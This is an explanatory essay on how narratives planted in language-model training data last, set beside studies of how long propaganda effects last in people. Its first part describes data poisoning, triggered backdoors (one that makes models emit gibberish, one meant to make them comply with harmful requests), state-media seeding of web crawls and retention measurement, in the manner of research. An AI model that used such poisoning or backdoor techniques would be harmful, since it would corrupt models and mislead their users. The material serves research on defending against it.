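# How long narratives planted in training data last in language models

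## Planted narratives and what it means for one to last

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how existing text continues. Its training text runs to trillions of words, much of it from the public web, and governments, companies and the model's developers can all shape part of it. A planted narrative is an account of events, their causes and who is to blame that someone adds to the training text so that a model will repeat it or reason from it. Security researchers treat this practice as a form of data poisoning, and some writers on propaganda call it "LLM grooming".

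A state's account of events can end up in a language model through its training data. In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article promoting a popular Kremlin falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text, stored the article at least 17 times that year. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), tested whether the article had reached a model by giving the article's opening to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training text ends in December 2023. The model completed the rest almost word for word.

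The test does not establish the lab's conclusion that once such material is in a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, the only fix is a full retrain. Llama 3.1 405B Base is a base model, meaning that Meta had not yet turned it into an assistant. Completing an article from its opening differs from offering the same account to a user who asks about Ukraine. The lab also could not get the model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages that Common Crawl held from another Russian operation, so archived text does not always leave such a trace. The case therefore leaves open whether the biolabs story would still shape answers after Meta's later training, after a user disputed it, or after a developer tried to remove it.

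### The stages of training and where text can enter

Developers train a model in stages, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail for a family of models whose training data is fully public. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a huge corpus, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller set of documents, in this case 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The word "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training that is intermediate in size. Olmo 3 then had a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of training on long documents before its base model was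 complete.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more probable than the worse one. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers and receives a reward for those that meet some criterion, such as correctly solving a mathematics problem. After release, anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again on a smaller dataset or update it with new documents through continual pretraining.

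Planted text could enter at any of these points, but an outsider's best chance is pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check their post-training data by hand, which nobody can do for a pretraining corpus. Even so, most outside text never reaches the final corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planted comments on ordinary web pages. They estimated that about 0.13% of crawled pages would both accept such a comment and carry it through text extraction and filtering into the final corpus. That is still roughly twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to the corpus they studied.

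Narratives can also enter a model less obviously through midtraining, because other models now prepare much of the text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a midtraining mixture that was 90% new data. Many different open-source models cleaned, rewrote and filtered documents for it and worked out answers to tasks. The developers used many models so that no single model's quirks would dominate. This should dilute a slant peculiar to one model, but it would do little against a slant that all of them had picked up from the same web.

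A chatbot can also repeat a narrative it didn't learn in training, by looking up web pages when a user asks a question. This is easier to correct, since an operator can block the site. Durability refers to what the model learned in training, so it doesn't cover narratives the chatbot only looks up.

### Who does the planting

The clearest suspected case of outsiders targeting language models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) relayed a warning from the American Sunlight Project, which tracks disinformation, that the network seemed designed more to influence chatbots than to persuade people. By DFRLab's count, Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.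 Most appeared too late for the lab to look for them in Llama 3.1.

Developers plant text too, usually to make a model safer. For example, Anthropic has trained its Claude models on documents about Claude's guiding principles and on fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably.

State influence on the open web is different because the state may never have had models in mind. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that open training corpora contain news the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They observed that the mechanism resembles poisoning but "does not necessarily require intent". *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media at up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. The RT article probably belongs here too, since nothing in the audit indicates that RT wrote it for models. A strict definition of planting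 would exclude these narratives, but the question of how long they last is the same.

How a narrative might last depends partly on who plants it. Outsiders have no control over the training that follows their text, while a developer controls every later stage and can repeat the message in each. A government with a large press does not depend on any one model retaining its account, because each new crawl of the web collects it again. The same narrative could then appear in successive generations of models even if each retained little of it.

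### Claims, narratives, dispositions and backdoors

Discussions of poisoning often conflate four things that training text can instil. The simplest is a single false claim. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained models on dialogues in which California is larger than Texas. A reader can check such a claim against a reference work, and once it is corrected, nothing else needs correcting.

A narrative links events with causes and blame. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, identify one by the actors it names, the causal relation it draws between them, the way it assigns responsibility, and whether an answer treats the whole account as credible. One of their two examples is the narrative that NATO expansion forced Russia into war with Ukraine, which shifts responsibility away from Russia's decision to invade. The other is that the United States exploits Taiwan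 and is likely to abandon it when convenient. Some statements in a narrative may be true, such as that NATO expanded, so a model can get every checkable fact right and still convey the narrative. Makovska and Fletcher therefore count an answer as reproducing the narrative only if it presents the account as a credible explanation, not if it mentions the account to reject it.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many subjects that isn't tied to a particular statement. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining text about how AI systems behave changed how the resulting models behaved.

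A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, typically an odd string of characters. One of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted made a model produce gibberish. Without the trigger, the model's output was indistinguishable from that of a model that had never been trained on the planted text.

Evidence about backdoors does not transfer easily to narratives. DFRLab supports its warning about propaganda with a finding that as few as 250 documents can compromise a large model, but Graf and colleagues describe that finding as one about backdoors. Unlike a nonsense trigger, a story about the causes of a war competes with everything else people have written about that war. Backdoors also differ in how well they last. The gibberish backdoor survived post-training when the planted text made up only 0.001% of training tokens, while another, meant to make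 models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training even at 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues tested planted beliefs only at 0.1%.

Most planting experiments have tested claims or preferences. Zhang and colleagues used factual and product comparisons. Graf and colleagues measured whether a model favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. Slocum, Minder and colleagues came closer to narratives in *Believe It or Not* (2025), where they built each false fact into a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. But many of their facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, involve nobody to blame. Makovska and Fletcher studied political narratives, but ones that their models already reproduced, and did not try to trace them to training text. *Characterizing Narrative Content in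 Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports that the amount of narrative in training corpora has received almost no systematic attention.

Any conclusion about how long narratives last is therefore an inference from these experiments, and it could be an overestimate or an underestimate. The parts of a narrative may support one another, so that later training would have to undo many connections to remove it. Or a narrative may depend on several parts staying intact, and so break down sooner than a bare claim. None of these experiments compared a planted claim with a full planted narrative.

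### Four tests of durability

Durability is how much of a planted narrative's effect remains after an event that might have reduced it. Four such events matter in practice, and each needs its own test.

One way a planted narrative can last is by surviving later training. To test this, researchers measure the narrative's effect on the model, train the model further, for example through post-training or a company's own fine-tuning, and then measure the effect again.

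**Resistance to challenge.** These tests leave the model's weights unchanged and challenge the planted fact within a conversation. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Such tests measure more than whether a model will state a claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained to adopt facts from their instructions did so more convincingly than models given only the instructions, but they gave way under repeated pushback. In this literature, "belief" means a consistent tendency to assert a claim and act on it, and implies nothing about inner experience.

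**Return after apparent removal.** Unlearning, training meant to remove specific knowledge or behaviour, can stop a model from giving an answer without erasing what produced it. Makovska and Fletcher used an abstract puzzle to test for the NATO narrative before and after unlearning. In the puzzle, an alliance A expands near B, and B attacks C. Before unlearning, none of 27,720 answers identified A, B and C as NATO, Russia and Ukraine and gave the original story of cause and blame; afterwards, 43 did. These answers were a tiny fraction of the total, but a test that used only direct questions would have missed them.

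A planted narrative may pass into a second model if that model learns from text the first one wrote, rewrote or selected. Graf and colleagues tested one step of this process by having a model rewrite web text that contained planted material. Rewriting preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted claims but removed the strings meant to cause gibberish. Ordinary-sounding assertions therefore seem more likely than backdoors to spread this way, although the experiment did not train a second model on the rewritten text.

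These tests can give different results. For example, a narrative might fade from an assistant during post-training after text from the base model had already introduced it into another model's training data.

### Measuring retention

For survival through later training there is a simple measure, retention:

R = E_after / E_before

E, the effect of the planted text at a given stage, is the score of the model that saw the text minus the score of a clean control at the same stage. The control is an otherwise identical model that did not see the text, and both models must go through the same later training.

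Suppose, for example, that before post-training the planted model's answers agree with a narrative on 80% of test questions and the clean control's answers agree on 50%. After post-training, the figures are 56% and 50%. The effect has fallen from 30 percentage points to 6, so R = 6/30 = 0.2, which means one fifth of the effect remains.

Without the control, we would see only a fall from 80% to 56%, which looks as though 70% of the effect had survived. The error could be even larger: if post-training had also moved the clean control to 56%, none of the planted effect would remain, but the planted model's score would be the same. The same problem appears in real data from Graf and colleagues. With planted text at 0.1% of training tokens, their largest model favoured the planted side in 71.5% of comparisons before fine-tuning and 54.0% after. On their own, these scores suggest a fairly durable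 bias. Measured against clean models of the same size, however, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, a retention of about 0.14.

The choice of control also matters. When Waight and colleagues trained an open model further on Chinese documents, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. Scripted news had the strongest effect, but ordinary web pages had one too. Comparing the model trained on scripted news only with the original model would therefore have overstated the effect of the government's scripts, because Chinese text in general produces some of the shift.

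In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem with documents that carried no planted message. They repeated the midtraining of a small open model, replacing some of the original text with several thousand chosen documents. They used the developer's released run as the control and put both models through the same post-training. The retrained model became better at predicting the documents it had seen, but also at predicting similar documents it had never seen. If the researchers had not subtracted that general shift, the effect of training on a document would have looked about twice as large.

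Banaei and colleagues found that 89% of the corrected effect remained after post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues' retention figure was 14%. The first study measured how predictable a document's wording was to the model, and the second measured which of two companies the model favoured. A trace of the wording can evidently outlast an influence on answers, so a retention figure should be reported with a description of what was measured. Retention is also a ratio, so it becomes unreliable when the initial effect is small, and a high value may describe an influence too weak to matter.

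All of this requires the clean twin. Researchers can train one themselves if the model is small, or use an existing one if the developer has published its data and training runs. Only the developer could train one for a commercial model, so outside auditors can measure how slanted the model's answers are but cannot calculate how much of a planted effect remains after later training.

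## Studies of generations raised under propaganda

Researchers cannot raise the same generation both with and without propaganda, so they lack the identical, unexposed group needed to calculate how much of a message people retain. They rely instead on natural experiments, in which events exposed some people to a message but not others who were similar. In the best-known case, Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still more anti-Semitic than other Germans five or six decades after the regime fell. Other campaigns had no measurable effect, and a few turned people against the message.

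### Comparisons that replace the clean control

The simplest design compares birth cohorts, groups of people born in the same years. If a regime ran the schools for twelve years, people who were children then should differ from those who grew up earlier or later. But members of a cohort also share an age. In a single survey, an attitude that people acquire as they grow old looks the same as one they acquired at school. A second survey ten years later helps only partly, because the mood of the whole country may have changed in between. Since a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, no statistical method can separate the effects of age, birth cohort and survey period without a further assumption. Researchers call this the age-period-cohort problem.

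Regional comparisons look for places that the propaganda reached at different times or with different force. They are strongest in combination with cohorts, in a design called difference in differences. Suppose province A changes its textbooks and province B keeps the old ones. The estimated effect is then

effect = (A_younger − A_older) − (B_younger − B_older)

where each term is the average attitude of students who entered school just after or just before the change. If trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.4 between the two groups in A, and from 3.0 to 3.1 in B, the estimate is 0.3. Province B does the job that the clean control does for a language model, but only if trust would have risen equally in both provinces without the new books.

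### Children schooled under the Nazis

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) provides the fullest evidence that indoctrination can last. It uses the German General Social Survey, which in 1996 and 2006 included seven questions about Jews, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample contained about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. Voigtländer and Voth classed respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 4% met this definition.

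About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, more than double the share in the cohorts on either side. *Taught to hate* (2015), a summary for general readers by the same two economists, gives a figure of around 3% for people born after 1950. After adjusting for education, sex, views of the economy and other characteristics, the economists estimated that the 1930s cohort was 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. Ordinary attitudes also differed, with the cohort scoring 0.35 points higher on the average of all seven questions than everyone else, who averaged 3.15.

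Old age alone can't explain this, because people born in the 1920s were older still and fewer of them held extreme views. The 1920s cohort had also gone through Nazi schools and youth organisations, so its lower share of extremists needs explaining too. Its attitudes were more hostile than normal on average, but its share of extremists was higher than normal only among women. Voigtländer and Voth argue that many of the extremist men had died. Young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and fewer men of this cohort survived in places with a record of anti-Semitic violence. The result for women makes this explanation credible, although they proposed it after seeing the data.

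The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. When the researchers included only people born before 1950, the excess fell from 5.8 points to 3.9. About a third of the 5.8-point excess therefore reflects how much less anti-Semitic younger Germans are.

To find out where the indoctrination had worked best, Voigtländer and Voth looked at elections from 1890 to 1912, before the Nazi party existed. Several parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme ran for the national parliament in those years, and in some districts they won over 40% of the vote. A century later, just over 2% of all respondents were committed anti-Semites in the third of districts where these parties had done worst, compared with nearly 8% in the third where they had done best. The gap covers respondents of every age and persists among those born after 1945, so Nazi schools can't explain all of it.

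The 1930s cohort stood out further in districts with a history of anti-Semitic voting. The cohort's excess was an estimated 4.3 points in districts where the anti-Semitic parties had won no votes, and about 8.3 points where they had won 10%. Existing prejudice roughly doubled the effect but was not necessary for it. The estimate for districts without such votes is less certain because it includes places where the parties never put up a candidate, so their potential support there is unknown.

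Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, and the study's cohort comparison can't separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of indoctrination. The link to old voting patterns makes the war a less likely explanation, but children in anti-Semitic districts could have picked up the same views at home from adults whom the regime had encouraged to voice them. The survey also located people by where they lived when they answered, so anyone who had moved since childhood would blur the comparison between districts.

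### How fast the effect fades

Voigtländer and Voth measured the effect half a century later, but nobody had asked these Germans the same questions in 1945. Their study therefore gives a value for E_after in the retention formula but none for E_before. The 5.8-point effect could be nearly all of the original effect or a small part of it.

East Germany comes closer to a proper measurement, because researchers have surveyed its people repeatedly. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) compared East and West Germans' views after reunification in 1990 on whether the state, rather than private individuals and companies, should provide financial security for groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans favoured the state more, even after adjustment for their economic interests, and the difference was largest among older people, who had lived under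 communism longest. The gap narrowed between the 1997 and 2002 surveys, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close in one to two generations if it kept narrowing at that rate.

The gap between East and West Germans did not keep narrowing at that speed. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, 2023) added a survey from 2017. In 1997, East Germans had been between 14.8 and 17.8 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to want the state to take responsibility, depending on the group in need. By 2017, the gap on support for the unemployed had shrunk enough that it seemed likely to close by 2025. But the gap on support for the sick had fallen only from 11.3 points in 2002 to 9.8 in 2017, so about 87% of it remained after fifteen years. At that pace, it would take another 98 years to close.

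Even this slow convergence had little to do with people changing their minds. Among the 2,327 people who answered all three surveys, the gap did not narrow significantly after 2002. In the wider sample, it narrowed mainly because younger Germans, whose views differed less between East and West, replaced older ones. West Germans had also come to favor the state more over the two decades, so the gap could shrink without East Germans giving up what they had learned.

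It is less clear what East Germans had learned, since communism was a way of life as well as a doctrine. According to the NBER digest article *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accepted that the effect could come from teaching in schools or be "simply due to becoming used to an intrusive public sector". High unemployment in the East after reunification also explains part of the gap. The first survey took place seven years after reunification, so the figures exclude any attitudes that collapsed at once and cover only the slow part of the decline.

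Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2014), in *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes*, studied the length of exposure to communism across fourteen formerly communist countries. They used surveys from 1990 to 1992 and from 1998 to 2001, and counted the years each person had lived under communism from the age of six. This helps separate the effect of exposure from that of age. In a country where communism lasted 45 years, for example, a 55-year-old and a 75-year-old in 1990 had the same exposure. Communism also began at different times in different countries, so people of the same age could have different exposure.

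People who had lived under communism for thirty more years supported democracy less, by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Much of this gap came from differences between countries. When Pop-Eleches and Tucker compared only people in the same country and survey year, the effect was about 60% smaller, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect on support for capitalism was a quarter of a standard deviation and hardly changed in the stricter comparison. So longer exposure did affect attitudes more, but the shift was modest for thirty additional years.

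The effect on support for democracy appeared in all fourteen countries except East Germany, where longer exposure made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the findings on the welfare state, which concern another attitude and mostly compare East Germans with West Germans. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest that West German broadcasts, which many East Germans could receive during the Cold War, may be part of the reason. If so, people with regular access to the opposing view took in less of the official one. But communism also ended differently in East Germany, which joined an existing democracy, and one exception isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

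The case that people are uniquely impressionable in childhood is weaker than the German findings alone would suggest. In the stricter comparison, years under communism between the ages of 6 and 17 reduced support for democracy, while adult years did not. But when Pop-Eleches and Tucker returned to the subject in *Communism's Shadow* (2017), they reached a different view. In an interview for ZOiS's *Meet the Authors*, Pop-Eleches said that living through communism as an adult had shaped attitudes to democracy, markets and welfare "to a large extent". Early exposure had the expected effect mainly on views of gender equality.

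### Separating textbooks from everything else

A child in Nazi Germany met the same message at school, in the compulsory Hitler Youth, on the radio and at the cinema. Voigtländer and Voth tried to separate these influences by checking whether the cohort's excess antisemitism was larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head. None of the three made a difference. They concluded that schools and youth organisations probably had the most influence. But these were the same everywhere, so comparing towns could not test their effect, and the conclusion rests on ruling out the alternatives.

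Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces switched one after another to new high-school politics textbooks, which the government had designed to shape students' views. Each switch applied only to students entering high school that year, so two students from the same province, a year apart, could study different books while seeing the same news. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested the textbooks' effect directly, using a 2013 survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. It compared the change in views between cohorts in provinces that had switched with the change in provinces that had not.

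Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and rated China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of unrestricted democracy and free markets, as the government had intended. Without adjustment for province or year, the share of students who rated their trust in local government 4 out of 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher under the new curriculum.

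Other parts of the reform failed. Students' sense of national identity and their views of ethnic minorities did not change significantly. Support for protecting the environment fell instead of rising. Cantoni and colleagues thought this might be because students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, another government priority. Political behaviour such as voting did not change significantly either, although Peking University students had few chances to vote.

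Students may have learned only which answers were safe, although Cantoni and colleagues asked for opinions in a form unlike exam questions, and the answers varied widely. Almost two-thirds of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or below, which suggests that many felt free to be critical. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates took part, but the response rate hardly differed between users of the old and new books. A bigger limitation is that the students attended one of China's most selective universities and may absorb textbooks unusually well.

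The study provides little evidence about durability, because the students had left school between about one and four years earlier and still lived under the government that wrote the books. It is mainly useful here for showing that written propaganda can shift attitudes, at least in the short run, even when readers know who produced it and why, and can check it against opposing views on the internet.

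### When propaganda fails or backfires

The influence of anti-Nazi news on German radio faded soon after the Nazis took over the stations. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared places with better and worse access to radio, which depended more on geography than on politics. From 1930 to early 1933, political news on the radio was hostile to the Nazis, and the party won fewer votes where more people could listen. In the paper's 2013 version, the researchers report that this effect vanished within a month of the Nazi takeover of the stations.

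The persuasion of the previous three years may have worn off as soon as the broadcasts stopped, or it may have survived and a month of pro-Nazi broadcasts cancelled it out. Vote counts can't distinguish these explanations because they record only the net result. Either way, the earlier message did not protect listeners against the later one.

Once in power, the Nazis used radio to recruit members and stir up hostility to Jews. Broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities, but the effect depended on what listeners already believed. It was strongest where anti-Semitism had historically been high, while the broadcasts reduced support for anti-Semitic policies where it had been low. A campaign that looks moderately successful across a country could therefore have succeeded greatly in some places and failed in others.

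This finding goes further than that of Voigtländer and Voth, who found that the effect was smaller in districts with little prejudice, but not reversed. The difference may be due to the audiences, since six-year-olds had fewer opinions to compare propaganda with than adults did, and could not avoid their lessons as adults could turn off a radio. The radio findings also show that short-term effects do not always last. Broadcasts changed what people did in the 1930s, but the number of radio subscribers in a town did not predict how anti-Semitic its children would be in old age.

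Compulsion can provoke resistance. In the early twentieth century, American authorities tried to assimilate German-Americans, partly by forcing their children to attend school in English. Cantoni and colleagues cite work by the economist Vasiliki Fouka which found that such policies backfired. They use this finding to question whether official teaching always persuades, since students who recognise its purpose may turn against it. But German-Americans had families and communities with their own identity to defend, while the Chinese students had no comparable reason to reject an account of their own country's institutions.

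In Pop-Eleches and Tucker's stricter comparison, Stalinism had only a marginal effect, and the less repressive communist regimes that followed had a clearer one. They had expected Stalinism, as the harshest period, to indoctrinate people most effectively. They suggest that it may have converted some people and alienated others, leaving an average effect close to zero. Their data couldn't test this, but it is another reason not to treat a null average as proof that nobody was influenced.

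### Effects that outlive the audience

Some effects have appeared in people who were never exposed to the original propaganda. Voigtländer and Voth found more anti-Semitism among people born after 1945, and even after 1975, in towns where people born in the 1930s held the most extreme views. This held after controlling for the towns' older voting history. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar found a similar pattern among about 870 Germans born between 1990 and 1999. Those with at least one East German parent tended to want a larger role for the state, although the difference was statistically significant on only two of five questions, and narrowly so on one of them. Being born in the East made no difference by itself. The most likely explanation is that parents passed on their views.

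*The Birth of a Nation*, a film released in 1915, portrayed the original Ku Klux Klan as heroes who rescued the American South after the Civil War. About 10 million people saw it within two years. It toured the country until 1919, but many counties never showed it because they had no suitable theatre. *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate* (Ang, 2023) used this uneven spread to trace the film's effects and found that a county was four times more likely to have a lynching in the month after the film arrived.

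Distributors may have chosen places where the Klan would have grown anyway, so to estimate later effects Ang compared counties that had a theatre in 1914, before the film existed, with counties that did not. By this method, showing the film made a county 66 percentage points more likely to have a chapter of the revived Klan by 1930. It also raised the chance of having a hate group in the early 2000s by 37 points, and added 1.2 hate crimes per 100,000 people a year, an 85% increase over the average.

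These estimates are implausibly large for the effect of one three-hour film. A simple comparison gives a smaller gap, with Klan chapters in 56% of counties that showed the film and 25% of those that did not. Ang argues that this gap might be too low, partly because some screenings may not appear in any surviving newspaper. The method still assumes that theatres had no other connection with the Klan's growth, which is open to doubt because towns with a theatre in 1914 differed from towns without one. Ang checked this assumption in Kansas, which banned the film, and found no link there between early theatres and the Klan. Ang also found no separate effect from a popular 1918 comedy.

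Despite these checks, Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate"*, re-examined the data and rejected all the main findings, calling the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed". Kaestner argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and collapse in the 1920s. Econ Journal Watch, which published the critique, noted that it was ready too late for Ang to reply in the same issue. Because the findings are disputed, the film is weak evidence for any particular effect size.

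The mechanism Ang proposes is still useful because it does not depend on anyone remembering the film. Ang attributes nearly all of the modern effect to the Klan chapters that formed in the 1920s. Members kept meeting and recruiting, and later groups borrowed their rituals and took on new enemies whom the film had never mentioned. If this is right, an organisation lasted and kept producing the message, which a survey of individual memories would not have detected.

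The film is also the closest to a planted narrative, meaning an account that assigns causes and blame. *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) used it to study the spread of the "Lost Cause", a racist retelling of the Civil War. According to Ang's summary, the study found that newspapers adopted more of the language of reconciliation between North and South after screenings. Most of the other studies measured general attitudes, such as trust in officials or support for markets. The German survey included a question about whether Jews were to blame for their own persecution, but the published cohort results combine that answer with others.

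### Conditions under which effects last

Agreement with existing belief is the condition with the most evidence behind it. It increased the effect of Nazi schooling on children and determined whether Nazi radio persuaded listeners or repelled them. Ang found that the film led to Klan chapters in the 1920s in almost every kind of county, but that it influenced Klan activity in the 1960s mainly in counties with a history of racial violence, high church membership, and strong support for the Democratic Party (then the party of segregation in the South). A message may therefore gain acceptance in many places at first but last only where it fits existing beliefs. However, prejudiced communities also keep repeating the message after the campaign ends, so these studies cannot show whether the campaign itself instilled the belief more firmly there or the belief was just reinforced more afterwards.

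The next most consistent condition for lasting effects is long exposure through institutions that people could not avoid. The clearest effects come from twelve years of Nazi rule and four decades of communism, when the state controlled schools as well as news. No study here shows that a brief exposure still influenced the people who had it decades later.

There is less evidence on whether indoctrination lasts longer when children hear no opposing views. Regimes that indoctrinated children also silenced their critics, so it is hard to tell whether a lasting effect comes from the propaganda or from the lack of opposing views. East Germany's exception is weak evidence that the lack of opposing views matters. Yet some Germans born in the 1930s kept Nazi ideas through fifty years in a society whose schools, media and laws rejected them, beginning with re-education under Allied occupation. Later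 exposure to opposing views evidently does not undo all the beliefs formed without them.

Parents, neighbours or an organisation usually reinforced the effects that lasted. None of the long-run studies followed people who had been cut off from all such reinforcement, so they can't show how long a person would hold a belief if nobody repeated it.

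## Experiments on how persuasion fades and is corrected in people

Experiments can show what happens to a belief after a message stops, because the researchers know when each person received it. In most experiments on political persuasion, the effect shrinks within days or weeks, but the effect of Nazi schooling was still visible after half a century. The experiments use much weaker messages and end much sooner, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

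### How quickly campaign messages fade

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists decide at random when its advertising would start in 18 media markets and how much television time it would buy. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) polled voters by telephone throughout, using markets where the advertisements had not yet started as the control group (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*). According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, the television advertisements raised Perry's standing by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they ran (*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*). The effect the following week was −0.17 points, so roughly none of the gain remained.

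The main advertisement showed Texan landscapes and praised the state's people and recent achievements. It gave viewers little to reason about and assigned no blame. The experiment therefore shows how fast a pleasant impression fades, and a narrative may fade more slowly.

In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) estimated how quickly the effect of campaign advertisements faded in several American elections. For the 2000 presidential race, they matched about 12,000 interviews with the advertisements that had run in each person's area over the previous six weeks. The advertisements' effect had a half-life of about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was one or two days, and they found no effect from advertisements more than about five days old.

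A half-life can give a misleading picture of what happens later. If an effect lost half its strength every h days, the amount left after t days would be

E(t) = E(0) × 2^(−t/h)

Hill and colleagues estimated that 5% to 10% of the persuasive effect in the presidential race remained after six weeks. With a half-life of four days, only 0.07% would have remained. Most of the effect disappeared quickly and the rest faded slowly, so no single half-life describes the whole process. Their half-life estimates ranged from 2 to 11 days, depending on which curve they fitted.

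Hill and colleagues suggest that people process messages in two ways. Most people form an opinion when someone asks for it, using whatever they happen to remember, so a message stops affecting their opinion once they forget it. A few adjust their opinion as they hear the message and store the result, which can last after they have forgotten the message. This fits an experiment by Chong and Druckman on attitudes to urban growth, in which even strong arguments had lost most of their effect after 21 days, except among the people most inclined to think arguments through.

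Campaigns choose where to advertise, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. But the advertisements had no measurable effect on people who reported watching no television news, as one would expect if the advertisements were responsible. The pattern also appeared in actual votes in the 2000 election, where each viewing of an advertisement on the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of a viewing in the preceding six weeks.

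The effects of written arguments can last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five opinion articles and found that they shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale for at least a month. The effect might have lasted because opinion articles give reasons, or because participants read them as part of a study, whereas viewers may only half-watch an advert between programmes.

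### Repetition, retraction and forgotten sources

A false claim can also gain or keep influence when people have no good reason to believe it. One example is the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate 60 plausible but obscure statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that reappeared, whether they were true or false, and did not change for the others.

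The effect of repetition on belief also fades. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr had 567 people read statements and rate their truth after different delays. Repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones on a seven-point scale when people rated them immediately, and 0.14 points higher after a month. About a fifth of the effect remained, which is a lot for a single reading of a trivial statement but too little to turn disbelief into belief.

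The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep relying on a claim after they have seen it retracted. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint to explain details such as the thick smoke, even though they remembered the correction. They relied on it less when the reports offered another cause, such as evidence of arson.

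Walter and Tukachinsky combined 32 such studies, with 6,527 participants, in a 2020 meta-analysis. People who had received a correction were still slightly more influenced by the false claim than people who had never seen it, with a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came late. The average remaining influence is small, but it matters for narratives in particular because they explain events, and a retraction removes the explanation without supplying another. A survey that measures only belief in the claim could miss reasoning that still depends on it.

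The sleeper effect is a hypothesized increase in persuasion over time. The idea is that people at first discount a message from an unreliable source, but later remember the message and forget where it came from. In 1953, Kelman and Hovland had students hear the same talk from a trustworthy or an untrustworthy speaker. Three weeks later, the two groups' opinions no longer differed much, unless the researchers reminded them who had spoken.

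But the gap could have closed just because the trusted speaker's influence faded, without the other speaker's growing. In 1974, after repeated failures to find any growth, Gillig and Greenwald asked whether it was time to abandon the idea of a sleeper effect. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín did find growth, mainly when the arguments were persuasive at first and people learned about the source only after hearing them. The sleeper effect is therefore probably real but limited to particular conditions, so it is no reason to expect that discredited propaganda will generally become more persuasive over time.

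### Access to other sources and direct argument

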